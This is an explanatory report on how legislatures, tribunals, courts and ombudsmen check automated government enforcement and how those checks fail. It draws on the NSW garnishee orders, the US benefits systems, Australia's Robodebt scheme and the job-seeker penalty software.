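# Institutional Checks on Automated State Enforcement, and How They Are Eroded

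## How state enforcement is checked, and what automation changes

State law enforcement means finding breaches of the law, deciding the consequences and imposing them. Tax offices, welfare agencies, police forces and border authorities all do this, and more and more of them use software for it. Enforcement is automated when software detects a suspected breach, decides on it or imposes the consequence, and fully automated when no official decides the individual case. An institutional check is a body or procedure outside the enforcing agency's control that can stop, correct or expose what the agency does. Familiar examples are parliaments, tribunals, courts and ombudsmen. Most of these developed when officials handled cases one at a time.

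The use of such software has spread quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, cites a 2020 count of 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies. A survey two years later found more than 1,200, though that figure includes planned uses, and both counts cover every kind of use, not just enforcement.

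### Detection, decision and execution

A speeding fine passes through three stages: detection, decision and execution. Detection once required an officer at the roadside, but now a camera measures the speed and photographs the number plate. The second stage is deciding whether there was an offence, who is liable and how much they owe. A program can do this by reading the plate, looking up the registered keeper and taking the amount from a table. Execution means collecting the money, which software can also do, by adding a surcharge when the deadline passes and finally instructing a bank to pay.

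Mistakes differ from stage to stage. The camera may misread a plate, the register may still list the previous owner, and the surcharge may fall on someone who was in hospital when the letters came.

Dutch authorities issued more than 7.9 million traffic fines in 2024, almost six million of them for speeding, according to NL Times' *Over half a million fewer traffic fines issued in 2024*. A first reminder adds 50% and a second doubles the new total, so a €50 fine becomes €150. The agency that collects the fines has asked for more freedom to stop these increases, which it said can have "evidently unreasonable consequences", according to NL Times' *Gov't collection agency wants to ditch automatically increasing fines*. In 2025, its outgoing head still called the surcharges out of all proportion, as Dutch News reported in *Traffic fines have become excessive*.

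The Australian state of New South Wales went further in automating the seizure of money. Its revenue agency, Revenue NSW, collects unpaid fines partly through garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The agency issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021). Every night its software sent the major banks a file naming thousands of people. The account holders had no warning, and some of them, including people who lived on welfare payments, found their accounts empty.

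### The checks and what each one needs

Officials who decided cases by hand could be harsh and inconsistent. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the Dutch student-grant office of the mid-twentieth century, where staff might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Over the following decades, the state restricted this kind of discretion. Legislatures required every official act to rest on a general law, superiors countersigned decisions, legal staff reviewed some of them in advance, and citizens gained the right to object and then to go to court.

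These are the checks that bear on enforcement today:

| Check | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Gives the agency its legal authority and its money, can withdraw both, and can open an inquiry | Knowing that a system exists and what it does |
| Merits review | A tribunal decides the person's case afresh, on the facts as well as the law | A person who learns of the decision, appeals in time and can obtain evidence |
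| Judicial review | A court rules on whether the decision was lawful and can set it aside, usually without remaking it | A record of how the agency reached the decision, and a claimant who can afford the case |
| Ombudsman or auditor | Investigates across many cases and publishes what it finds; can recommend but usually not order | Access to files and staff, and an agency that responds to criticism |
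| Official inside the agency | Refuses to sign a decision that looks wrong, or tells outsiders about it | A position from which to see individual cases |

The official in the last row is an individual inside the agency, not an institution, but has often been the first to notice that something is wrong. Full automation removes that person from the process.

All five need accurate information, the power to provide or bring about a remedy, and time to act before the damage is permanent. In New South Wales they had too little of each. When complaints about emptied accounts began to arrive, neither the complainants nor the NSW Ombudsman knew that a machine was issuing the orders. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* noted that state agencies had no duty to report their use of such technology to Parliament, so Parliament had no routine way of finding out either.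 The money left the account before anyone could object. The Fines Act gave no right of appeal against a garnishee order, so debtors had to find a way to challenge one through the ordinary courts.

The Ombudsman's questions led the agency to start leaving a minimum sum in each account in August 2016 and, in 2018, to introduce a machine-learning model meant to spare vulnerable people. The Ombudsman also suggested that Revenue NSW take legal advice on whether the whole process was lawful. He later learned that it had not done so, and commissioned an opinion himself. The statute allows an order only if the fines commissioner, or someone acting with the commissioner's authority, is "satisfied" that the law permits enforcement against the debtor. Counsel concluded that between early 2016 and March 2019 no such person had reasoned about the matter at all, and that the process was therefore unlawful.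 After March 2019 a member of staff approved the orders in bulk when a summary report showed green lights, but counsel doubted that this met the statutory requirement.

In his final report, the Ombudsman found the system unlawful up to March 2019 and "wrong" for the next three years because the people approving the orders lacked complete information. The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW had accepted all his recommendations, although the Ombudsman could not compel it to. This happened only in 2024, some eight years after the automated orders began.

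Governments write detailed rules because programmers need them, and Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that these rules also leave little discretion to a judge who reviews the resulting decision. The discretion that officials once had has moved to the system's designers, who never see an individual case.

### Due process, and what happens to it in code

Due process is the American name for the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes away a person's liberty or property. Other legal systems have their own versions. Its core requirements are notice (a warning of what the agency intends to do and on what evidence), reasons, and a hearing before someone impartial. For the speeding fine, that would mean a letter giving the time, place and speed, a look at the photograph, and a chance to explain that the car had been sold.

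American law attaches these rights to individual decisions. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that property owners who faced a special tax because of their individual circumstances had a right to be heard. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it held that a rule for everyone requires no individual hearings, since they would be impracticable. People instead have a say in such rules through the rule-making procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its choice.

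The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems merge making rules with deciding individual cases, and follow the procedure for neither. For example, food-stamp law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. That changes the rule for everyone in the system, although nobody has published the new rule or invited comment on it. The software then applies the rule to each person, who sees only the result.

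Colorado's benefits system, launched in September 2004, is her main evidence. Programmers altered more than 900 rules when they coded them, and the system produced hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%. The altered rules are documented, but the before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from bad code and how much from staff still learning the system.

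Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the Colorado system does not. The caseworker may have entered a fact wrongly, in which case she should have a hearing about it, or the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives, in which case the public should have had a say in that rule. The system kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so she could not find out which procedure she had been denied.

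A hearing may not help someone who loses food stamps because of a software error. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, and an expert who could examine the code is expensive. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest and the errors that extra procedure would prevent against its cost to the government. One person's food stamps will rarely outweigh an expert's fee. Citron objects that this calculation is wrong for software, because the cost of examining the code arises once, while the benefit recurs in every later decision that the same code would have got wrong.

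Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, go further and argue that automation can undermine the case for giving agencies power. On the usual American account, Congress may delegate power to agencies because the world is too complicated for legislators, and agencies can build up expertise and adjust to circumstances. An agency loses both advantages when it hands its decisions to a system it does not understand. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how many hours of home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect the errors the claimants had found. Better notices and hearings would not fix this lack of understanding. Calo and Citron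 partly concede the limits of their evidence. Their theory concerns federal agencies, but most of the cases come from the states, and lawsuits bring the worst systems to light.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as entirely separate from performance. It argues that the people a system governs will not accept its authority, even if it is accurate, unless they can follow its reasons and get a credible review of its decisions.

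### Why governments automate all the same

One argument for automation is that agencies have few enforcement staff and a practically unlimited number of potential violators. *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024), a deliberately "realist" account, quotes a 1963 headline about the US tax authority's new computer: "Tax Cheaters Out of Luck: That Robot Will Getcha." Another argument is that human decisions are inconsistent. Some judges in the US disability-benefits system grant 10% of claims and others 90%, and the agency now uses software to catch mistakes in their draft rulings. A third is that automation saves money. According to Citron, Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43% after automating benefits.

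Engstrom replies to the critics that automation both causes and corrects errors, so sweeping new legislation is unlikely and most disputes will go to court under existing law. He acknowledges that this law offers little help. Individual appeals reverse individual errors but seldom change the design that produced them. Following *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts mostly refuse to review an agency's choice of whom to pursue, so they cannot review much automated detection. He also observes that many of the notorious systems were simple if-then rules that anyone could have printed out and read, which suggests that secrecy and weak oversight did more harm than technical complexity.

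### Self-validation

A check can have every formal power it needs and still fail if its only evidence that a system works correctly comes from the system itself or from the agency that runs it. This problem, called self-validation, takes three forms, and a driver whose number plate someone has copied could encounter all of them.

The tribunal accepts the camera record as proof that the driver's car was there, and the driver has to prove that it was not.

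*The overseer relies on the agency's account.* For example, an ombudsman might ask whether wrong matches are common, and the agency might reply that they are rare. Even a determined investigator has trouble avoiding this reliance. In New South Wales, for instance, the legal opinion rested on a statement of facts that the NSW Ombudsman drew up with Revenue NSW.

*The appeal repeats the same check.* A clerk reviewing a fine looks up the plate in the same register, gets the same name and confirms the fine. Shared databases make this more likely. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns each year, and that the income figures from these decisions go into a national register that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. An agency that reviews its own decision against that register will find the same figure again.

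Statistics can validate a system in the same circular way. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 notices and 20,000 of them are wrong. Only 600 people appeal, all of them among the 20,000 wronged (3%), and 480 of them (80%) win. If the agency counts only reversals as errors, it will report an error rate of 0.48%, when the true rate is 20%, about forty times as high.

The reported error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of wronged people who appeal and the share of those who win: 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.0048, or 0.48%. It therefore falls whenever appeals become harder. If a shorter deadline or a more confusing letter halves the number of appeals, the reported rate drops to 0.24%, even though the notices are no more accurate. The 120 wronged people who appealed and lost are recorded as cases the system decided correctly.

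A better estimate has to include the people who never appealed. An auditor could draw 400 notices at random and investigate each from the beginning, using evidence from outside the system. About 80 would be wrong, putting the true error rate at 20%, plus or minus four percentage points.

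## Robodebt: tribunal rulings the government did not follow

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to find welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their wages, and to demand money back from them. Officials called the scheme the Online Compliance Intervention, but it became known as Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and that none of the debts had a sound legal basis. Terry Carney is a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals against these debts.

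The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, designed and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation.

### How averaging produced a debt

Under Australian social security law, Centrelink assesses earnings by the fortnight, adjusting each payment according to what the recipient reports earning in that fortnight. The tax office, however, holds annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how Robodebt compared the two. The software spread a person's annual employment income evenly over 26 fortnights. Where this average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight, the software treated the difference as income they had hidden. Centrelink invited them to prove otherwise and demanded repayment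 if they could not.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly report earning nothing while on the benefit, and the tax office correctly records their income for the year as A$26,000.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
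| Earnings reported to Centrelink | None required | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The average makes it look as though the person hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on the benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Each payment then appears to have been A$450 too high, and over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

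A second person might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and lied about it while claiming. The tax office's figure for this person is also A$26,000. Because the annual total is the same in both cases, it might justify asking a question but cannot establish a debt. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and Carney notes that the government already held data showing that many recipients' earnings varied.

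Centrelink had used averaging before, but sparingly. According to the Law Society Journal, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that officials usually had the recipient's agreement and other information to support the result. Officials also investigated discrepancies by hand, which limited them to about 20,000 debts a year. Carney writes that once the government removed officials from the process, Centrelink could raise that many debts in a week.

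The law required Centrelink to show that it had overpaid someone in a particular fortnight. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof and left recipients to disprove the income average Centrelink had used. Some debts dated from 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from a casual job they had left more than five years earlier.

Officials at the Department of Social Services saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, who worked on means-testing policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers also advised that year that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. To proceed lawfully, the government would probably have needed Parliament to change the legislation.

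In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a proposal for the scheme that mentioned neither income averaging nor the legal difficulty it raised. An earlier briefing for the minister had projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new legislation was necessary. Whatever his intent, Parliament did not get to vote on averaging, and the people who received the debts were left to challenge it.

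### The tribunal's rulings

The main way for welfare recipients to challenge a debt was merits review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. This was free, but they first had to ask Centrelink to review its own decision. Their cases then went to the tribunal's first tier, which held hearings in private and did not publish its rulings. Each ruling decided one person's debt and set no binding precedent.

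Carney delivered the first of his five rulings against Robodebt on 8 March 2017. He held that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was neither strong evidence nor sound mathematics, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported.

A department that loses a case like this can accept the reasoning and change its practice, or it can appeal, but Human Services did neither. It went on averaging other people's incomes, and because it did not appeal, the cases never reached the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. The Royal Commission found that this had shielded Social Services from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

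The manager of the appeals branch, a Ms Bundy, told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and even a branch of 400 people could not read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Despite this volume, a ruling that cast doubt on every debt in a programme deserved more attention than a dispute about one person's circumstances. At least one of her colleagues warned in an email that failing to appeal against a "zero-debt" decision would "open up Pandora's box". The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and bringing the important ones to senior officials.

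In September 2017, after almost 40 years of service, Carney learned that his appointment would not be renewed. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found too little evidence to infer that he and others had lost their posts as part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased", because it left him free to criticise the scheme in public sooner.

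Many other tribunal members had reached the same conclusion as Carney, but published counts of their rulings differ. The Canberra Times, citing the Royal Commission's report, gives 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because it was based on averaging. A minister cited the same report for a count of 424, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its *Report* (2023) on 7 July and a corrected version four days later, which may explain the difference. A third figure, 220, is too low to be explained by a small correction and presumably covers a narrower group of rulings. Some uncertainty was inevitable because Human Services had not labelled the Robodebt cases, so staff had to search the files by hand for earnings that stayed suspiciously constant from one fortnight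 to the next.

The tribunal did accept averaging in another 114 cases, but the Royal Commission found that those rulings had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. The department could have appealed to obtain an authoritative answer on which rulings were right.

The 431 and 114 cases add up to 545, about one for every 1,450 debts. Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Nobody knows how many people gave up after Centrelink's internal review, because counting those cases was not feasible. People who reached the tribunal won about four times in five. Every debt in the scheme lacked a legal basis, but counting only the debts that Human Services lost at the tribunal would have given an error rate of 0.05%.

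### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. In January 2017 Human Services paused it to fix some of the problems recipients had faced, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it on his own initiative. He relied on the departments for their legal advice on the scheme.

In February his office asked Social Services for any such advice. The department's first reply left out the 2014 advice, which had cast doubt on averaging. After a second request, the department sent it on 1 March, together with new advice that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

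The covering explanation contained three misleading statements: that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging after Social Services raised concerns in 2015, that Social Services therefore no longer thought new legislation was necessary, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislative and policy requirements, and Human Services resumed it. Carney had given his first ruling a month earlier, but the tribunal had not published it.

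The deception only partly explains this outcome. By March the Ombudsman had the 2014 advice, even if the department had explained it away, and Carney criticises the Ombudsman's office for failing to scrutinise whether the scheme was lawful. The office could have commissioned its own legal opinion, as the NSW Ombudsman later did when he investigated automated seizures from bank accounts.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body decided in April 2024 to take no action, and its inspector then found that its commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent delegate reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025.

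Its report, published in March 2026, concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, both by omitting the 2014 advice and through the three statements. It classed her conduct, and Withnell's in 2015, as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four:

- Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had questioned whether he knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading.
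- Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, over allegations that she had helped to mislead Cabinet and had kept legal problems from the Ombudsman. One allegation was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a report it had nearly finished. PwC produced eight documents for the investigators, and none recorded such an instruction.
- Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, over an allegation that she had dishonestly failed to give proper advice on averaging.
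- Catherine Halbert of Social Services, over the same replies to the Ombudsman for which the investigators blamed Wilson.

These conclusions concern corruption, a narrower question than whether somebody did their job well. The investigators applied the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial, and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution. The case against each of Wilson and Withnell depended on what they had told its investigators, which is not admissible against them in a criminal trial. Wilson, for instance, had conceded that she probably left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. The investigators thought that without this admission, a jury could not rule out that somebody else had removed the advice, or that she had believed the statements in the second reply.

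### What stopped the scheme

In 2018, Carney published a journal article calling the scheme a legal and moral injustice, and his criticism prompted Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In August, the firm's draft advice was that averaging was impermissible. Holmes found that the draft should have led officials at least to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, at once. Instead, they left it unfinished and did not act on it.

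Early in 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March a government solicitor advised Human Services that the scheme was probably unlawful. The department dropped her debt and so avoided a judgment on the scheme's legality, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported, and it continued the scheme for months.

The next test case succeeded. Deanna Amato first heard of her A$2,754 debt when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an old address, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*. When she did not reply, it averaged her income over part of 2011–12 and added a 10% penalty. Victoria Legal Aid, a state-funded legal service, supported her case. Few people would go to court alone over a debt that size, and the average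 Robodebt was smaller, at roughly A$2,200.

In September 2019, while Amato's case was under way, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government conceded the point, and on 27 November the Federal Court made orders, agreed by both sides, declaring her debt unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

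A later Ombudsman's inquiry found that even then the agency, now called Services Australia, kept recovering money for some months on existing debts that it knew were probably unlawful, according to HR Career's *Audit reveals robodebt tail*. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million. The minister for government services, Stuart Robert, admitted that debts based on averaged income were "not sufficient under law", Government News reported.

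The refunds returned people's money but did not compensate them for the harm. The class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* sought that compensation, and the government settled it for A$112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, according to iTnews. In his 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them to a court.

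After the Royal Commission published its findings, the class members appealed for more compensation. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the debts repaid or written off at A$1.751 billion and the total including the later settlement at A$2.4 billion.

In his view, the courts could stop Robodebt only because it broke the law. He asks what would have happened if Parliament had authorised a scheme with the same bad arithmetic, and doubts that the checks of the time would have ended it without a change of government.

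### The repairs

The government has carried out most of the Royal Commission's recommendations on the Ombudsman and the tribunal. In February 2025 Parliament required agency heads and public servants to help the Ombudsman. Anyone who withholds reasonable assistance may commit an offence (The New Daily, *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*, 2025). The law also gives the Ombudsman new powers to obtain information, including remote access to agencies' records (Brookes, *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*).

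The access is probably more useful than the duty. Wilson's conduct was already serious enough to count as corrupt, so another obligation might not have deterred her. But an investigator who could search the department's files in 2017 could have found the 2014 advice without asking for it, along with the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown whether the advice concerned a different proposal.

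A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Several of its powers address the ways in which Human Services had contained its defeats:

- The tribunal must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy or administration, whether or not the agency appeals.
- A Guidance and Appeals Panel of senior members can hear important cases, and most other members must take its decisions into account.
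- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- Its leaders can report a systemic problem to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, a revived body that monitors the review system. An agency then has three months to tell the council what it has done.

Carney accepts that these changes stop agencies from hiding adverse rulings as they did before, but he is less confident that they will correct the underlying problem. The law requires an agency to answer a referral but does not guarantee that it will fix anything. The council declined to hold an inquiry into the first referral, which concerned how Centrelink had assigned earnings to fortnights. The tribunal also failed to detect the unlawful penalties that a separate automated system imposed on job-seekers.

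At 20,000 debts a week, an agency could raise another 260,000 in the three months before its answer was due. Robodebt cannot have kept up that pace for long, since it produced 794,000 debts in about four years, but a new system could do a great deal of damage in that time. The tribunal also can't notice a problem until it receives an appeal, which is a weakness if only one debt in 2,000 reaches it.

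Much therefore depends on whether agencies learn from the cases they lose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that account for most of the tribunal's work: Services Australia, the Department of Home Affairs, the disability insurance agency and Comcare, which handles federal workers' compensation. The investigators read the agencies' documents and conducted 14 interviews, mainly with operational staff, but did not speak to people who had appealed.

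They found some improvement. Services Australia now analyses every incoming tribunal decision for wider implications before carrying it out, and it shares information with the Department of Social Services. The Royal Commission had criticised the lack of a system much like this.

None of the four had yet published a commitment to learn from tribunal rulings. They still seldom appealed against decisions they thought were wrong but not significant, and rarely started test cases to settle a doubtful point of law. This is a sensible way to save public money when a case depends on one person's circumstances, but officials may misjudge which cases are significant, as they did with Carney's.

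The agencies also paid little attention to cases they settled. Up to 81% of Centrelink cases that go to a second review end in settlement, and Services Australia did not systematically record why. Some people settle because they finally get a proper explanation, or because a legal aid lawyer helps them find better evidence. Others may have exposed a mistake that affects thousands of people. Without a record of the reasons, the agency cannot tell these cases apart, and a settlement leaves no ruling for the tribunal to publish.

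The government has been slower to open its automated systems to inspection. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would publish their algorithms and business rules (the instructions the software follows) so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted both recommendations, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as unfinished. The government refused to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, so the method behind a future scheme could stay hidden if only Cabinet papers describe it.

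From 10 December 2026, new privacy rules require disclosure when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. According to Carney, these rules may reveal that an agency uses such a program, but not how the program works. Someone in Amato's position might learn that software had calculated her debt without discovering that it had averaged her income.

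## Australian job-seeker penalties: the law changed but the software did not

In April 2022, Parliament softened the penalties for unemployed people who break the conditions of their benefit, but the software that imposed these penalties kept applying the old law until July 2024. Parliament had voted on these penalties, unlike the averaging behind Robodebt.

### Demerits, zones and penalties

The penalties are part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018. People on unemployment benefits must complete tasks called mutual obligations, such as attending appointments and applying for a set number of jobs. For most of them, the tasks are set by a provider, an outside organisation contracted by the government. The provider can give a demerit point to anyone who misses a task without a valid reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the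 framework, while Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the financial penalties.

Demerits move a person through three zones, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out:

| Zone | How a person enters it | What happens there | How to return to Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone starts here | No demerits | – |
| Warning | First demerit | The provider interviews the person after the third demerit; Services Australia assesses them after the fifth | Six months without a failure, or a finding that the person is not capable of the tasks |
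| Penalty | Services Australia finds the person capable of the tasks | The first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two; the third cancels the payment | Three months without a failure |

After a cancellation, the person must wait four weeks and then apply for the benefit again. They return to the start of the Penalty Zone.

Other penalties apply outside the zones. Someone with no demerits can lose four weeks' payment for refusing a suitable job. Providers and automated systems can also suspend a payment, and anyone who does not take the steps needed to restore it within four weeks can lose it altogether.

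### The decision nobody made

Before April 2022, the law said Services Australia "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if they had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may". The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. This person has broken the rule, but taking away a month's income might be the wrong response.

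An officer now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate in their circumstances. The software had no step for the second decision and cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officers did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate either, so the cancellations were unlawful.

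An official looked into each failure, so these decisions were not fully automated. The official's involvement did not help, because the official never exercised the discretion Parliament had created.

The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people, some more than once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the scheme, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 decisions. First Nations people were 46% of those affected but only about 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or a mental illness.

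The software was not updated because of miscommunication between two agencies, and between two teams within one of them. In April 2021 the employment department sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. The department described "may" as more flexible and said it did not want processes to change. Services Australia replied that it was "critically important" to discuss the wording. The agencies met a few days later, and the department then wrote that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of further questions. Inside the department, the policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording.

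Legislators were poorly placed to notice the problem. The bill contained a broad new discretion, but the accompanying explanation reflected the department's belief that nothing would change in practice. Parliament also depended on the agencies to update the software when it changed their powers.

### Tests that compared the system with itself

Both agencies had quality checks, but none found the error. The employment department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it also tested whether those rules matched the law. Because the agencies had left the old process in place, software that cancelled payments automatically would have passed the test against the business rules. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were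 lawful. This was self-validation, because the agencies tested the system against their own mistaken understanding of the law.

They had reason to be more suspicious. In April 2020 the department's IT staff had found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. A second error in 2021 had the same effect, and together the two affected 1,165 people. The department did not release a fix for either until August and September 2023, and the fix created a third error, which imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished reviewing the whole system and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

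Outside lawyers discovered the unlawful cancellations in September 2023 while advising the department on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the problem. Draft advice arrived in March 2024, but the cancellations continued until 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped them as soon as the lawyers raised the issue, but thought it knew enough by March to do so. By waiting, he wrote, the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

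The July 2024 pause did not cover cancellations under a different section of the law, which applies to people who do not restore a suspended payment within four weeks. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under that section before the department paused those cancellations too in September. The department did not announce the first pause in July and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. As late as February 2025, Services Australia sent a letter warning a job seeker that one more failure could lead to cancellation, a penalty that had been on hold since the previous July.

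Parliament had tried to guard against this sort of failure. The same 2022 Act required the head of the employment department to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards covering natural justice (fair procedure), human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility, but the Act set no deadline. The department drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then put it off after the Robodebt Royal Commission to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the framework and revised it later. He considered a delay of more than three years a failure to comply with the Act.

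The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted his recommendation to make one. It says it consulted on another draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

### Providers' decisions and compensation

The Ombudsman's second report, published in December 2025, looked at how people had reached the Penalty Zone. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported there. It rejected 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker, often because the person had been ill or had confused the time or place of an appointment.

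Services Australia assesses people before they can enter the Penalty Zone. From July to September 2024, it assessed 3,820 people with providers and found that 51% were not capable of meeting the requirements in their job plans. The main reason for this finding was information that the person had not disclosed before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed that the outcome depended heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves to an officer they had never met. Someone who could not explain their situation might enter the Penalty Zone, and could not appeal either the assessment or the demerits that led to it.

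A person who then lost their payment received a letter saying that they had no reasonable excuse, but not why, with information about review in small print at the end. The Ombudsman recommended that Services Australia give written reasons and that the employment department use the high reversal rates to find and correct providers who made poor decisions.

The department offered compensation only to people whose payments would have continued if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, so by its own later assessment most of the people affected should have kept their payments. It had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each.

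The Ombudsman called this approach unfair and unreasonable. The department's first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. People who disagreed with the outcome had to find evidence from up to three years earlier, and those with further losses, such as penalties for missed bills, had to make a separate claim. As with Robodebt, much of the burden of proof fell on people the government had treated unlawfully.

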